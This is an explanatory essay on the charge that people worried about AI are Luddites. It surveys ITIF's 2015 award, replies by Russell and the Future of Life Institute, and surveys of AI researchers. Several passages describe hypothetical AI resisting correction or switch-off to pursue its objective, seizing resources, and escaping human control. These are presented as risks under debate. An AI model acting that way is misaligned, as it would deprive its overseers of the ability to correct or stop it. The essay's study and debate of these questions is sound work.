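# The claim that only Luddites worry about AI, and the replies to it

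## Who calls people worried about AI Luddites, and what is the argument?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people call an opponent a "Luddite" to accuse them of fearing, misunderstanding or opposing new technology. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They took their name from Ned Ludd, a probably legendary leader, and objected to how employers used the machines. A blog post, *Luddites Didn't Stop Industrial Machinery; Cognitive Workers Won't Stop AI* (2026), lists their grievances: the new system cut wages, replaced skilled workers with cheaper labour, made worse goods and moved the gains from workers to owners. *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) discusses a modern parallel. Merchant, a journalist who wrote a book on the movement, sees bosses using AI as leverage over workers in a centuries-old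 struggle.

Most people who use the word "Luddite" today associate it with breaking machines and leave out the dispute over wages. The radio reporter Bowman (2026), in *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today*, notes that it is often a derogatory term for technophobes, but was not always so. *We should all be Luddites* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, also says that the word now suggests backwardness, but that the Luddites objected to the concentration of control and to what technology did to people. As that title shows, some critics of AI now accept the name.

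The Luddite charge is the claim that concern about AI risk comes from ignorance of technology or opposition to it, so others can dismiss it. AI risk here means the possibility that very capable AI escapes human control and does catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. This could happen without the AI hating people. If developers build a system whose objective differs from what people want, it might resist correction, because correction would get in the way of that objective. If the system is also better than people at planning, persuasion and programming, they might be unable to stop it. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all important tasks. Other people worry about jobs, privacy or the electricity that data centers use, and their opponents call them Luddites too.

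### The 2015 Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, gave an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst obstruction of technological progress. On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees and opened an online poll. One nomination went to "alarmists" who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", among them the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Another included Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky for seeking a ban on "killer robots".

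The other eight had little to do with AI. The US paper industry was listed for opposing electronic labels, and the Center for Food Safety for fighting genetically modified food. The list also included states that limited automatic license plate readers or banned red light cameras, and governments that sided with taxi drivers against car-sharing. A paper company protecting its sales has little in common with a physicist worried about extinction, but ITIF thought both were holding a technology back.

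In a report that accompanied the list, ITIF (2015) explained what it meant by neo-Luddites. It wrote that they no longer carry sledgehammers but wield "bad ideas", persuading policymakers and the public that innovation causes social and economic problems when, in ITIF's view, it solves them. It said they want a world largely free of risk and uncontrolled change. ITIF argued that living standards were at stake, because a society that will not support risk-taking will stagnate.

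On 19 January 2016 ITIF announced that the AI alarmists had won with 27 percent of the vote. That was a plurality in an online poll among candidates ITIF had picked, so it doesn't measure public opinion. ITIF mostly objected to the consequences of alarm, arguing that it distracts attention from the benefits of AI and that panic could discourage the public and private investment that progress needs. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, wanted AI development to speed up to improve productivity, jobs and wages.

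Atkinson also took back part of the insult. He said Musk and Hawking were "of course not" Luddites personally but pioneers of science and technology, who had nonetheless given "aid and comfort" to a growing neo-Luddite impulse in society. He found it ironic that Musk, who invested as much as almost anyone in AI research, including safety research, undid some of the good by talking about "summoning the demon". In remarks to the technology site CNET, which ITIF reposted, Atkinson called Musk "the antithesis of a Luddite". He said it was fair to ask for safe and responsible development, but the tone scared people.

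The award did not fit its most famous winners, Musk and Hawking. A month earlier, ITIF had defined neo-Luddites as people who want to foil technological progress, and its president now said that neither man was one. They won because of the effect their words might have on others. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark both replied to ITIF.

### The charge in 2025 and 2026

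In an article on the British Industrial Revolution, written after August 2025, ITIF still described "neo-Luddite, anti-corporate activists" whose goal is to slow AI, if not stop it. The article criticises an account of history in which capitalists took the gains of industrialisation while workers suffered for a generation or two. ITIF considers that account contested at best and thinks it is frightening legislators away from AI.

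The investor Peter Thiel, who has close ties to the Trump administration, has applied the word to people worried about AI risk. According to leaked recordings reported by SpaceDaily, he said in a lecture on 15 September 2025 that the Antichrist of the 21st century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave as examples the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that the lecture was part of a series of four, in which Thiel saw the danger in people who would halt or tightly control science in the name of safety, rather than in a reckless technologist.

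Most other recent uses of "Luddite" concern jobs and data centers. *The Nation* cited two examples aimed at the US senator Bernie Sanders. The *Washington Post* editorial board wrote that his idea of a nationwide ban on new AI data centers "would make the Luddites look good". A few months earlier, Sanders and Democratic committee staff had warned that AI could eliminate 100 million American jobs, and a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called this "Luddite legerdemain". *The Nation* replied that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had already speculated about AI eliminating half of entry-level white-collar jobs. According to Northeastern University, the word was common enough by the summer of 2026 for the *Wall Street Journal* to announce a "Hot Luddite Summer".

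### Four arguments under one name

People who call a critic of AI a Luddite may mean any of four things, and they rarely say which. People in this debate often leave premises unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where leading proponents and critics of AI have appeared. Of the 1,943 conclusions in the interviews, 76 percent rested on at least one premise the speaker left implicit. On extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and seldom about present facts.

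The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, and human coders checked the extracted chains for only thirty speakers. The approach still suits a charge that is often just the word "Luddite." Each of the four arguments below includes the premises it needs, even if its supporters don't state them.

The misunderstanding argument is about knowledge:

1. AI is a tool and has no aims of its own.
2. A thing without aims cannot decide to harm people or resist their control.
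3. People who fear that AI will escape control believe that it can.
4. Therefore they do not understand AI, and others can dismiss their fear.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, made this argument against Musk and Hawking in December 2014. The University of Washington's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, which consists of extracts, quotes him as writing that the dystopian view of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A program can be very good at a task without choosing its tasks, just as a calculator doesn't start its own calculations. He traced the confusion to people's fear of becoming irrelevant, and added that the software of the day could not pass a fourth-grade science test. AI systems have long since passed such tests, but the distinction between intelligence and autonomy does not depend on that example.

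In a 2016 report, ITIF listed the idea that AI will exterminate humanity as one of five "myths" about AI. It wrote that AI systems are "no different than shovels or tractors" and attributed the warnings to "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance". In a 2023 essay for his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that it is a "category error" to think AI will decide to kill humanity, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asked what observation could show the fear to be false.

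Andreessen saw a problem with inferring ignorance from fear, since some of the frightened people are "actual innovators of the technology". He said that questioning motives was not enough and that the arguments deserved an answer on their merits. After giving his answer, he questioned the motives too. He suggested that some of the innovators dramatise the danger because it makes their own work look important, and said that others are paid to worry and that "AI risk" as a whole has become an apocalyptic cult. These charges don't imply ignorance, since a person could understand AI perfectly and be guilty of all of them.

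The hostility argument is closest to the everyday meaning of the insult:

1. People who warn about AI oppose technological progress, from ideology or self-interest.
2. Such people would condemn any powerful new technology, whatever the evidence.
3. Therefore their warnings are no evidence that AI is dangerous.

Thiel's remark is the purest example, since his Luddite wants to stop "all science", including AI. ITIF made the same argument in its nominee report, and Atkinson spoke of "misbegotten ideology" and "misunderstood self-interest" when he announced the nominees. The first premise is about particular people, so its supporters have to establish it for each person. Atkinson tried to do this for Musk and Hawking but abandoned the attempt.

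A different argument looks at history and needs no view about anyone's character. Call it the track-record argument:

1. Important new technologies have regularly set off fears of disaster.
2. The disasters did not happen, or were small beside the benefits.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore the disaster that people fear from AI will probably not happen either.

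Andreessen is the argument's main author. He wrote that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a "moral panic", and he traced the fear back to the Greek myth of Prometheus, whom the gods tortured for bringing fire to humanity. Mary Shelley retold the myth in *Frankenstein*, and the *Terminator* films retold it with a robot. Andreessen granted that such stories make people take risks seriously, and that fire does burn down cities. But he argued that the myth leaves out how fire also kept people warm and made civilisation possible, and that it stirs up emotion where people need analysis. He limited his whole argument by conceding that new technologies have often led to bad outcomes, so a panic does not show that there is nothing to fear.

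Andreessen's essay alludes to the historical Luddites, without naming them, when it discusses work. He wrote that fear of mass unemployment has kept returning since the mechanical loom, most recently over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. He argued that machines lower prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and that this new spending creates new jobs. On this view, people who fear mass unemployment commit what economists call the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. David George, a partner at the same firm, repeated the case in May 2026, calling the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" and bad economics (Fortune, 2026). In *You can’t legislate away the future*, Dohrmann (2026) applied the pattern to opponents of data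 centers, writing that "the Luddites are rising again." He said their concerns deserve consideration, but that resistance rises whenever a technology transforms the economy.

Evidence about looms and wages bears fairly directly on AI and wages. To apply it to extinction, a defender of AI has to explain why AI is like a loom in that respect too. One possible reason is that neither has aims of its own, but then the track-record argument depends on the misunderstanding argument. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI at Meta, gave another reason in the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed. He argued that technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures, and he expects AI assistants to protect people from hostile AI much as spam filters protect them from junk mail.

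Finally, the cost argument grants the worried both knowledge and good faith:

1. AI will bring large benefits, and slower development would delay or forfeit them.
2. Warnings of catastrophe lead the public, investors and governments to hold AI back.
3. The catastrophe is too unlikely to justify that price.
4. Therefore people should stop issuing such warnings, whatever their motives or expertise.

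This was ITIF's real case against Musk and Hawking. In its 2016 report, it said that delay would mean lower growth in incomes, slower progress in health care and the environment, and less improvement in goods and services. Etzioni likewise wrote that "unjustified fears" could deprive humanity of advances that would save lives. By calling the fears "unjustified", he asserted the third premise, which few who make the argument defend separately. Someone who thinks the danger is real can accept the first two premises and conclude that the warnings are worth the delay.

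In 2026, officials and executives usually argued that worrying about AI does harm, and they often cited national rivalry. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reported that warning from David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), the head of the chipmaker Nvidia called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and said that overreaction could slow adoption and weaken America's competitive edge. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", saying that some high school students have become depressed after reading that AI will end the human race.

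President Trump joined in that September, calling the people asking to slow AI down a negative force and telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Two days earlier, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had asked the industry to slow down. All three run companies that build AI, so it is hard to accuse them of not understanding the technology.

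## How have Stuart Russell, the Future of Life Institute and Rob Miles answered?

### The reply to ITIF

Russell and Tegmark gave the first answer on 24 December 2015, three days after ITIF published its nominees. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, they called the accusation bizarre, because thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda that ITIF was attacking. Those researchers had signed two open letters, one in favour of making AI beneficial and one against autonomous weapons. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has tried since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks.

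ITIF had criticised Musk and Bill Gates by name. Russell and Tegmark added the computing pioneer Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the father of control theory, since both had warned that superhuman AI could be a problem for humanity. If those four are Luddites, they wrote, "the word has lost its meaning". Applied consistently, ITIF's use of the word covers people whom nobody would call enemies of technology. One such person is enough to refute the claim that only Luddites worry about AI, though the argument doesn't show how many there are or whether they are right.

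They also denied that the movement wanted to slow AI research. Its goal was to let the research continue by keeping AI beneficial, and they pointed to $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation for such work. In their view, a lack of safety research might slow AI down, since localised failures of control, such as the stock market's "Flash Crash", could reduce public confidence. So even a reader who only wants AI to advance has a reason to fund safety research. But this answer can't defend someone who really does want AI to stop from the charge of Luddism.

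ITIF worried that talk of danger would scare off funding. Russell and Tegmark replied that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate heated up, including a billion dollars for OpenAI, much of it from Musk. Investment might have risen even faster without the warnings, but its growth still counts against the argument that they hold AI back. ITIF had also written that nobody should debate whether superhuman AI was a long way off. Russell and Tegmark answered that surveys of AI researchers gave dates ranging from fairly soon to never, and that the hardest safety questions might take decades to solve.

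### Laughter and home insurance

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published later by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, lists as a common misconception the belief that only "luddites who don't know much about AI" are concerned about it or want safety research. When Russell mentioned this belief in a talk in Puerto Rico, the audience "laughed loudly". The institute had organised the conference, so the audience was not a neutral sample of AI researchers, but the laughter does show that the people there who worked on AI did not think the description fitted them.

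The institute also argued that people can support safety research without thinking the risk is high, just as homeowners buy insurance without expecting a fire. Suppose insuring a $300,000 house costs $600 a year. On average the buyer breaks even if the yearly chance of losing the house is 1 in 500, but many people would pay even if the chance were lower, because losing a home would hurt far more than losing the premium. In the same way, a "non-negligible" risk is enough to justify a modest investment in safety research.

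Insurance pays out after a fire, however, whereas safety research has to help prevent a catastrophe, so its value depends on whether it works. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* the share of that probability that the research would remove, *L* the loss and *c* the cost, the research is worth funding when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. Human extinction makes *L* so large that the research passes this test even when *p* and *r* are tiny, and a sceptic may distrust an argument that is so hard to defeat. The argument is also much stronger for funding research than for halting AI, because a halt would make *c* far larger.

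The same page has an answer to the misunderstanding argument, which starts from the premise that AI is a tool with no aims of its own. The Future of Life Institute grants that machines may lack consciousness or any sense of purpose, but replies that a heat-seeking missile still behaves as if its goal were to hit its target. Someone being chased by one would not be reassured to hear that machines can't have goals. A machine also doesn't need to be malicious to do harm. People who build a hydroelectric dam over an anthill don't usually hate ants. The ants are in danger because the builders are more capable than they are and want something else.

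### *Human Compatible*

Russell gave his fullest answer in chapter 6 of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a passage in which he described how technical audiences respond when they first hear about AI risk. Some deny that there is a problem. Others deflect, accepting that the problem is real but saying nobody should work on it because it has no solution, other things matter more, or it is best not to mention it. The rest propose a quick fix, such as switching the machine off.

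Russell treated the Luddite charge as a form of denial. His example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an IEEE Spectrum article adapted from a book chapter, was Etzioni's comparison of people who fear AI with weavers who threw their shoes into the looms. Russell called this comparison a "classic ad hominem argument", one that attacks the person making a claim instead of answering the claim. Even if Musk knew nothing about AI, finding out whether a machine with the wrong objective would resist correction would still mean examining the reasoning.

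He then argued that the charge of ignorance is false. Hawking was used to scientific reasoning, and Musk had supervised and invested in many AI projects. It would be even less plausible to call Gates, Turing, Wiener or the AI pioneers I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky unqualified. A list of eminent names can't show that the danger is real, but it matters because most people can't check the technical reasoning and have to judge partly by who finds it convincing. They could fairly discount a warning from someone who didn't understand the subject, and the list shows that they can't dismiss these warnings for that reason.

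People who worry about AI make personal arguments too. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected dozens of insults that sceptics have used, including "luddite", "technophobic" and "fearmongers". He attributed scepticism partly to sceptics' salaries, their biases and their ignorance of the literature, and compared denial of AI risk with denial of climate change. He also argued that most AI researchers are the wrong experts, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. If that is right, Russell's list of names is somewhat weaker evidence, because nobody on it specialised in AI safety either.

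LeCun had argued that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in, and the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker that fears of a robot takeover project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell replied to both that nobody has to build the instinct in, because staying switched on helps an AI achieve almost any objective. Calling him a Luddite does not answer this argument, because its soundness does not depend on who makes it.

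### Do warnings ignore the benefits?

Another version of the charge is that anyone who mentions AI's risks is denying its benefits or is against AI. Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions often overlook benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in an exchange with Musk that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity", and gave two reasons why the argument is backwards.

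The danger of AI depends on its benefits. If AI had nothing to offer, nobody would spend money developing it, and there would be no prospect of superhuman AI to worry about. A person who expects companies to build it has therefore already assumed that it will be very useful. People also have to deal with the danger to get the benefits, since they won't get to enjoy safer cars if they lose control of AI.

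Russell supported this with the history of nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, the industry's growth fell sharply. From 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, and by 2019 Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland had announced plans to do so. Public fear was partly responsible for the decline, and ITIF could cite that in support of its own view. But the fear followed real accidents, and keeping quiet about the hazards beforehand would not have prevented those accidents.

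The point about losing the benefits applies only if there is a serious risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion can agree with it and carry on as before. The point about why companies build AI holds whether or not the risk is serious, and it is enough to answer Zuckerberg.

Pinker thought the warnings were unnecessary because the "culture of safety" in advanced societies would remove any serious risk. Russell answered that a culture of safety consists of people who point out what could go wrong and find ways to prevent it, so telling them to stop would remove the safeguard Pinker was relying on. According to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Pinker also quoted Russell's observation that civil engineers just talk about building bridges, and never about building bridges that don't fall down. Pinker took this as a description of AI as it was, and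 concluded that beneficial AI is simply AI. But Russell was describing what he wanted AI to become. In his slides for a talk, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), he put the remark under the question of whether AI researchers could change how they define their field.

### Tribalism

Russell blamed much of the quarrel on tribalism, in which people split into camps for and against a technology and treat any concession as a defeat. His main example was a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, which said that superhuman robots were probably not possible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The report gave no argument for the claim, and he suspected that its writers were uniting to defend AI against what they saw as an attack. Russell found it odd to defend a field by saying it would never reach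 its goals.

The diagnosis is plausible, but it is a guess about motives, much like Etzioni's guess that people fear AI because they don't know what it will do to them. Unlike Etzioni, Russell also asked what evidence could show that no physical system outperforms the human brain, and that question would need an answer whatever the writers' motives were.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes Russell as allowing that reasonable objections to his view might exist, but writing that he had "yet to see such an objection". The reviewer admired the chapter and noted its modest thesis, which is only that AI will become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that this might be worth worrying about. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability or any exotic weapon. That makes it easier to defend, but it also justifies less. The chapter closes with a joke that sceptics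 and believers differ only in emphasis, since both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem, without panic or a ban on research.

### Rob Miles and the ten reasons

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, released the ironically titled "10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety" in 2020. *Is working on AI safety as dangerous as ignoring it*, a viewer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Miles argued against ten reasons taken from Russell. Russell had presented ten such reasons in his 2017 talk, each with a reply of a line or two. He answered the objection that mentioning risks might be bad for funding by listing nuclear power, genetically modified organisms, tobacco and global warming. Presumably he meant that silence about risk had not helped in any of those debates.

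One reason on Russell's slides was "You're just Luddites/anti-AI". In the blog post *10 reasons to ignore AI safety*, the corresponding item is "You are just against AI because you don't understand it". That sentence makes two accusations, that the critic opposes AI and that ignorance is the cause. Either could be true without the other, since plenty of people support technologies they don't understand. To the first, Russell replied by asking whether fusion researchers are Luddites if they point out the need for containment, and to the second, whether Turing, Wiener, Minsky, Gates and Musk are Luddites.

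The viewer had been hesitant about AI safety, and the video persuaded them to take it more seriously and perhaps make a career of it. Their one remaining worry was that safety research might advance AI and so bring dangerous systems closer. ITIF, by contrast, feared that concern about safety would hold AI back.

Russell spent much of the same talk on how to build AI, which is hard to reconcile with being against it. As a safety feature, he proposed giving a robot the sole aim of satisfying human preferences while leaving it unsure what they are. Such a robot has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and if it does nothing, the result is 0. If it waits for her decision, and she knows what she wants, she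 will allow the plan only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot certain of its objective would gain nothing by waiting. The uncertain robot's reason to wait depends on the owner judging well.

### How good is the nuclear analogy?

Nuclear engineers want reactors to run, and they also insist on controlling the reaction, so insisting on control is not a sign of hostility to a technology. This refutes the charge that someone is hostile to AI when the only evidence is that they have warned about it. It does not show that AI is dangerous, because a person can sincerely support a technology and be wrong about its hazards.

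Nobody disputed the hazard in a nuclear reactor when engineers designed its controls. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and the reaction grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average. With an average of 1.01, it becomes about 21,000 times as strong after a thousand rounds. Anyone who doubted the engineers could check the physics. In 2019 Russell had no comparable measurement for superintelligence. He had an argument about what a very capable machine would do if its objective were wrong, and sceptics rejected the argument's premises. ITIF had compared AI to shovels and tractors, which need no containment.

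The fusion version of the analogy is slightly different, because containing the fuel is part of making the machine work. The fuel has to be so hot that it would cool on contact with the walls and the reaction would stop, so researchers must contain it to get any power at all. This supports Russell's remark about bridges better than it supports a warning about catastrophe.

Some objections to nuclear comparisons are about weapons and don't address Russell's point. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* includes the objection that AI allows no mutually assured destruction, because a country that unleashed a catastrophic AI would also destroy itself. One speaker in the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed thought that likening AI to nuclear weapons encouraged unwarranted fatalism. The engineers in Russell's comparison were running power stations, and he thought the risks of AI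 were more than minimal but could be overcome.

Russell drew a closer nuclear parallel in the same talk. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The nuclear hazard was still hypothetical then, as the hazard from superintelligence was when Russell wrote. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, although it is one case, picked because the expert was wrong. The Future of Life Institute tells it alongside examples of technologies that were predicted but never arrived, such as fusion plants and flying cars.

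In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safeguards for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, before anyone knew how dangerous it was. They were developing the technique and wanted to keep using it. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a study by Katja Grace that found similarities between their concerns and those about AI, including the novelty of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. Many of the biologists' worst fears did not come true, and the authorities later relaxed the rules.

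## Do people who understand AI share the concern?

Russell answered the charge that people who worry about AI don't understand it by naming people who do understand it and are worried. Readers can check what those people said and whether others who understand AI agree.

### Four early warnings

Alan Turing raised this concern in two talks in 1951. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he expected thinking machines to overtake people quickly, and said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC broadcast, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

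Norbert Wiener came closer to the modern worry in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a 1960 article in *Science*. He wrote that people who start a machine they can't easily interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers, published a refutation in the same journal that year. He argued that a machine has no will of its own, an early version of the argument that people who worry about AI misunderstand it.

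I.J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a smarter one. The first would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good was not a Luddite, since he opened the same article by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

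Marvin Minsky's best-known warning is reported second-hand in Russell's textbook, which credits him with the example of a program that sets out to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Minsky himself wrote, in a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, that it is dangerous to hand a wish to a servant without understanding how the servant will carry it out.

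None of the four had seen a machine like the ones they described, so they were arguing from principle. Samuel showed that a competent person could reject the argument.

### The quarrel of 2015 and 2016

Some defenders of AI accepted that famous people were worried but said they were the wrong people. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted Oren Etzioni, who was. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered with a list of prominent AI professors and industry scientists who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its dangers. An article in *Popular Science* said that real AI researchers were unworried, based on interviews with four of them. Russell looked into it and found that all four thought long-term safety was important.

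Lists and interviews can't show how common a view is, so in 2016 Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, on when they thought superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, 41 percent of those asked. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

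Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that his poll had asked experts when superintelligence would come, not whether it was dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning counted him among those who saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell noted that the same answers would support the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

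Etzioni had been attacking the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* cited an earlier survey that did ask about harm. For that survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Vincent Müller approached the 100 most cited AI researchers, among other groups. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 had answered, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people.

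Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should assess claims about risk with data, though neither side had much data in 2016.

### What thousands of researchers said

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes. The median respondent gave 5 percent to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the mean was 9 percent.

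Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance. So about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33) expected AI to turn out well and also took disaster seriously. People who do AI research and expect it to benefit humanity are hard to call Luddites. A separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found the same combination. Forty-one percent saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public.

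One result from the 2023 survey supports the people who make the Luddite charge. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent said almost entirely and 44 percent said to a large extent. Most researchers also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. These views are compatible, because people can fear a real danger for mistaken reasons.

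The respondents did not want research to stop. Only 5 percent said much slower progress would make them most optimistic, while 30 percent chose somewhat slower progress and 39 percent chose faster progress. But 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49 percent in 2016.

### Did the worried answer more often?

Only 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. If worried people were more likely to answer, the results exaggerate the worry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints about the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He objected in particular to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van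 Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction with no explanation of how it would happen. Critics also noted that AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, had taken money from funders who campaign on extinction risk.

Grace replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents received $50, and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, and their median estimate for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was also 5 percent.

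This does not answer Dietterich's objection to the wording, but the bias hardly matters for the claim that only Luddites worry. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation puts the risk at zero, the 58 percent of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance would still number more than 1,500 published AI researchers. They would be a large minority of the field, about 8 percent of the roughly 20,000 invited.

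### Only three percent?

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, appear to have found the opposite. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed 4,260 people who had written AI papers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. On another question, 87 percent said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. The team concluded that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people use it. The team took the phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

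The two surveys can both be right. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. No answer got more than 11 percent, and only 7 percent named jobs, which doesn't mean the other 93 percent are unconcerned about them. Karanam, who sorted the answers for the London team, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values.

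The London survey probably has the worse problem with non-response. The team gives a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The final data include 4,260 people, about 4 percent of the 99,516 invited. Still, the result corrects an impression that the 2023 survey can leave, by showing that few AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, even though many think it is possible.

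### Are the unworried the ignorant ones?

Supporters of AI safety sometimes answer the Luddite charge by saying that sceptics are the ones who haven't read the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested this by asking 111 people with training or experience in AI how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the general idea behind Russell's reply to LeCun about staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

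People who knew the term were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Even this small correlation may arise because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also had participants read a short text, in some cases one by Russell, and their opinions barely changed. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, one would expect a bigger change, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

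The most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Seventy-seven percent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so some must have agreed with both. Field's sample was small and included safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the work, so none of these figures is precise.

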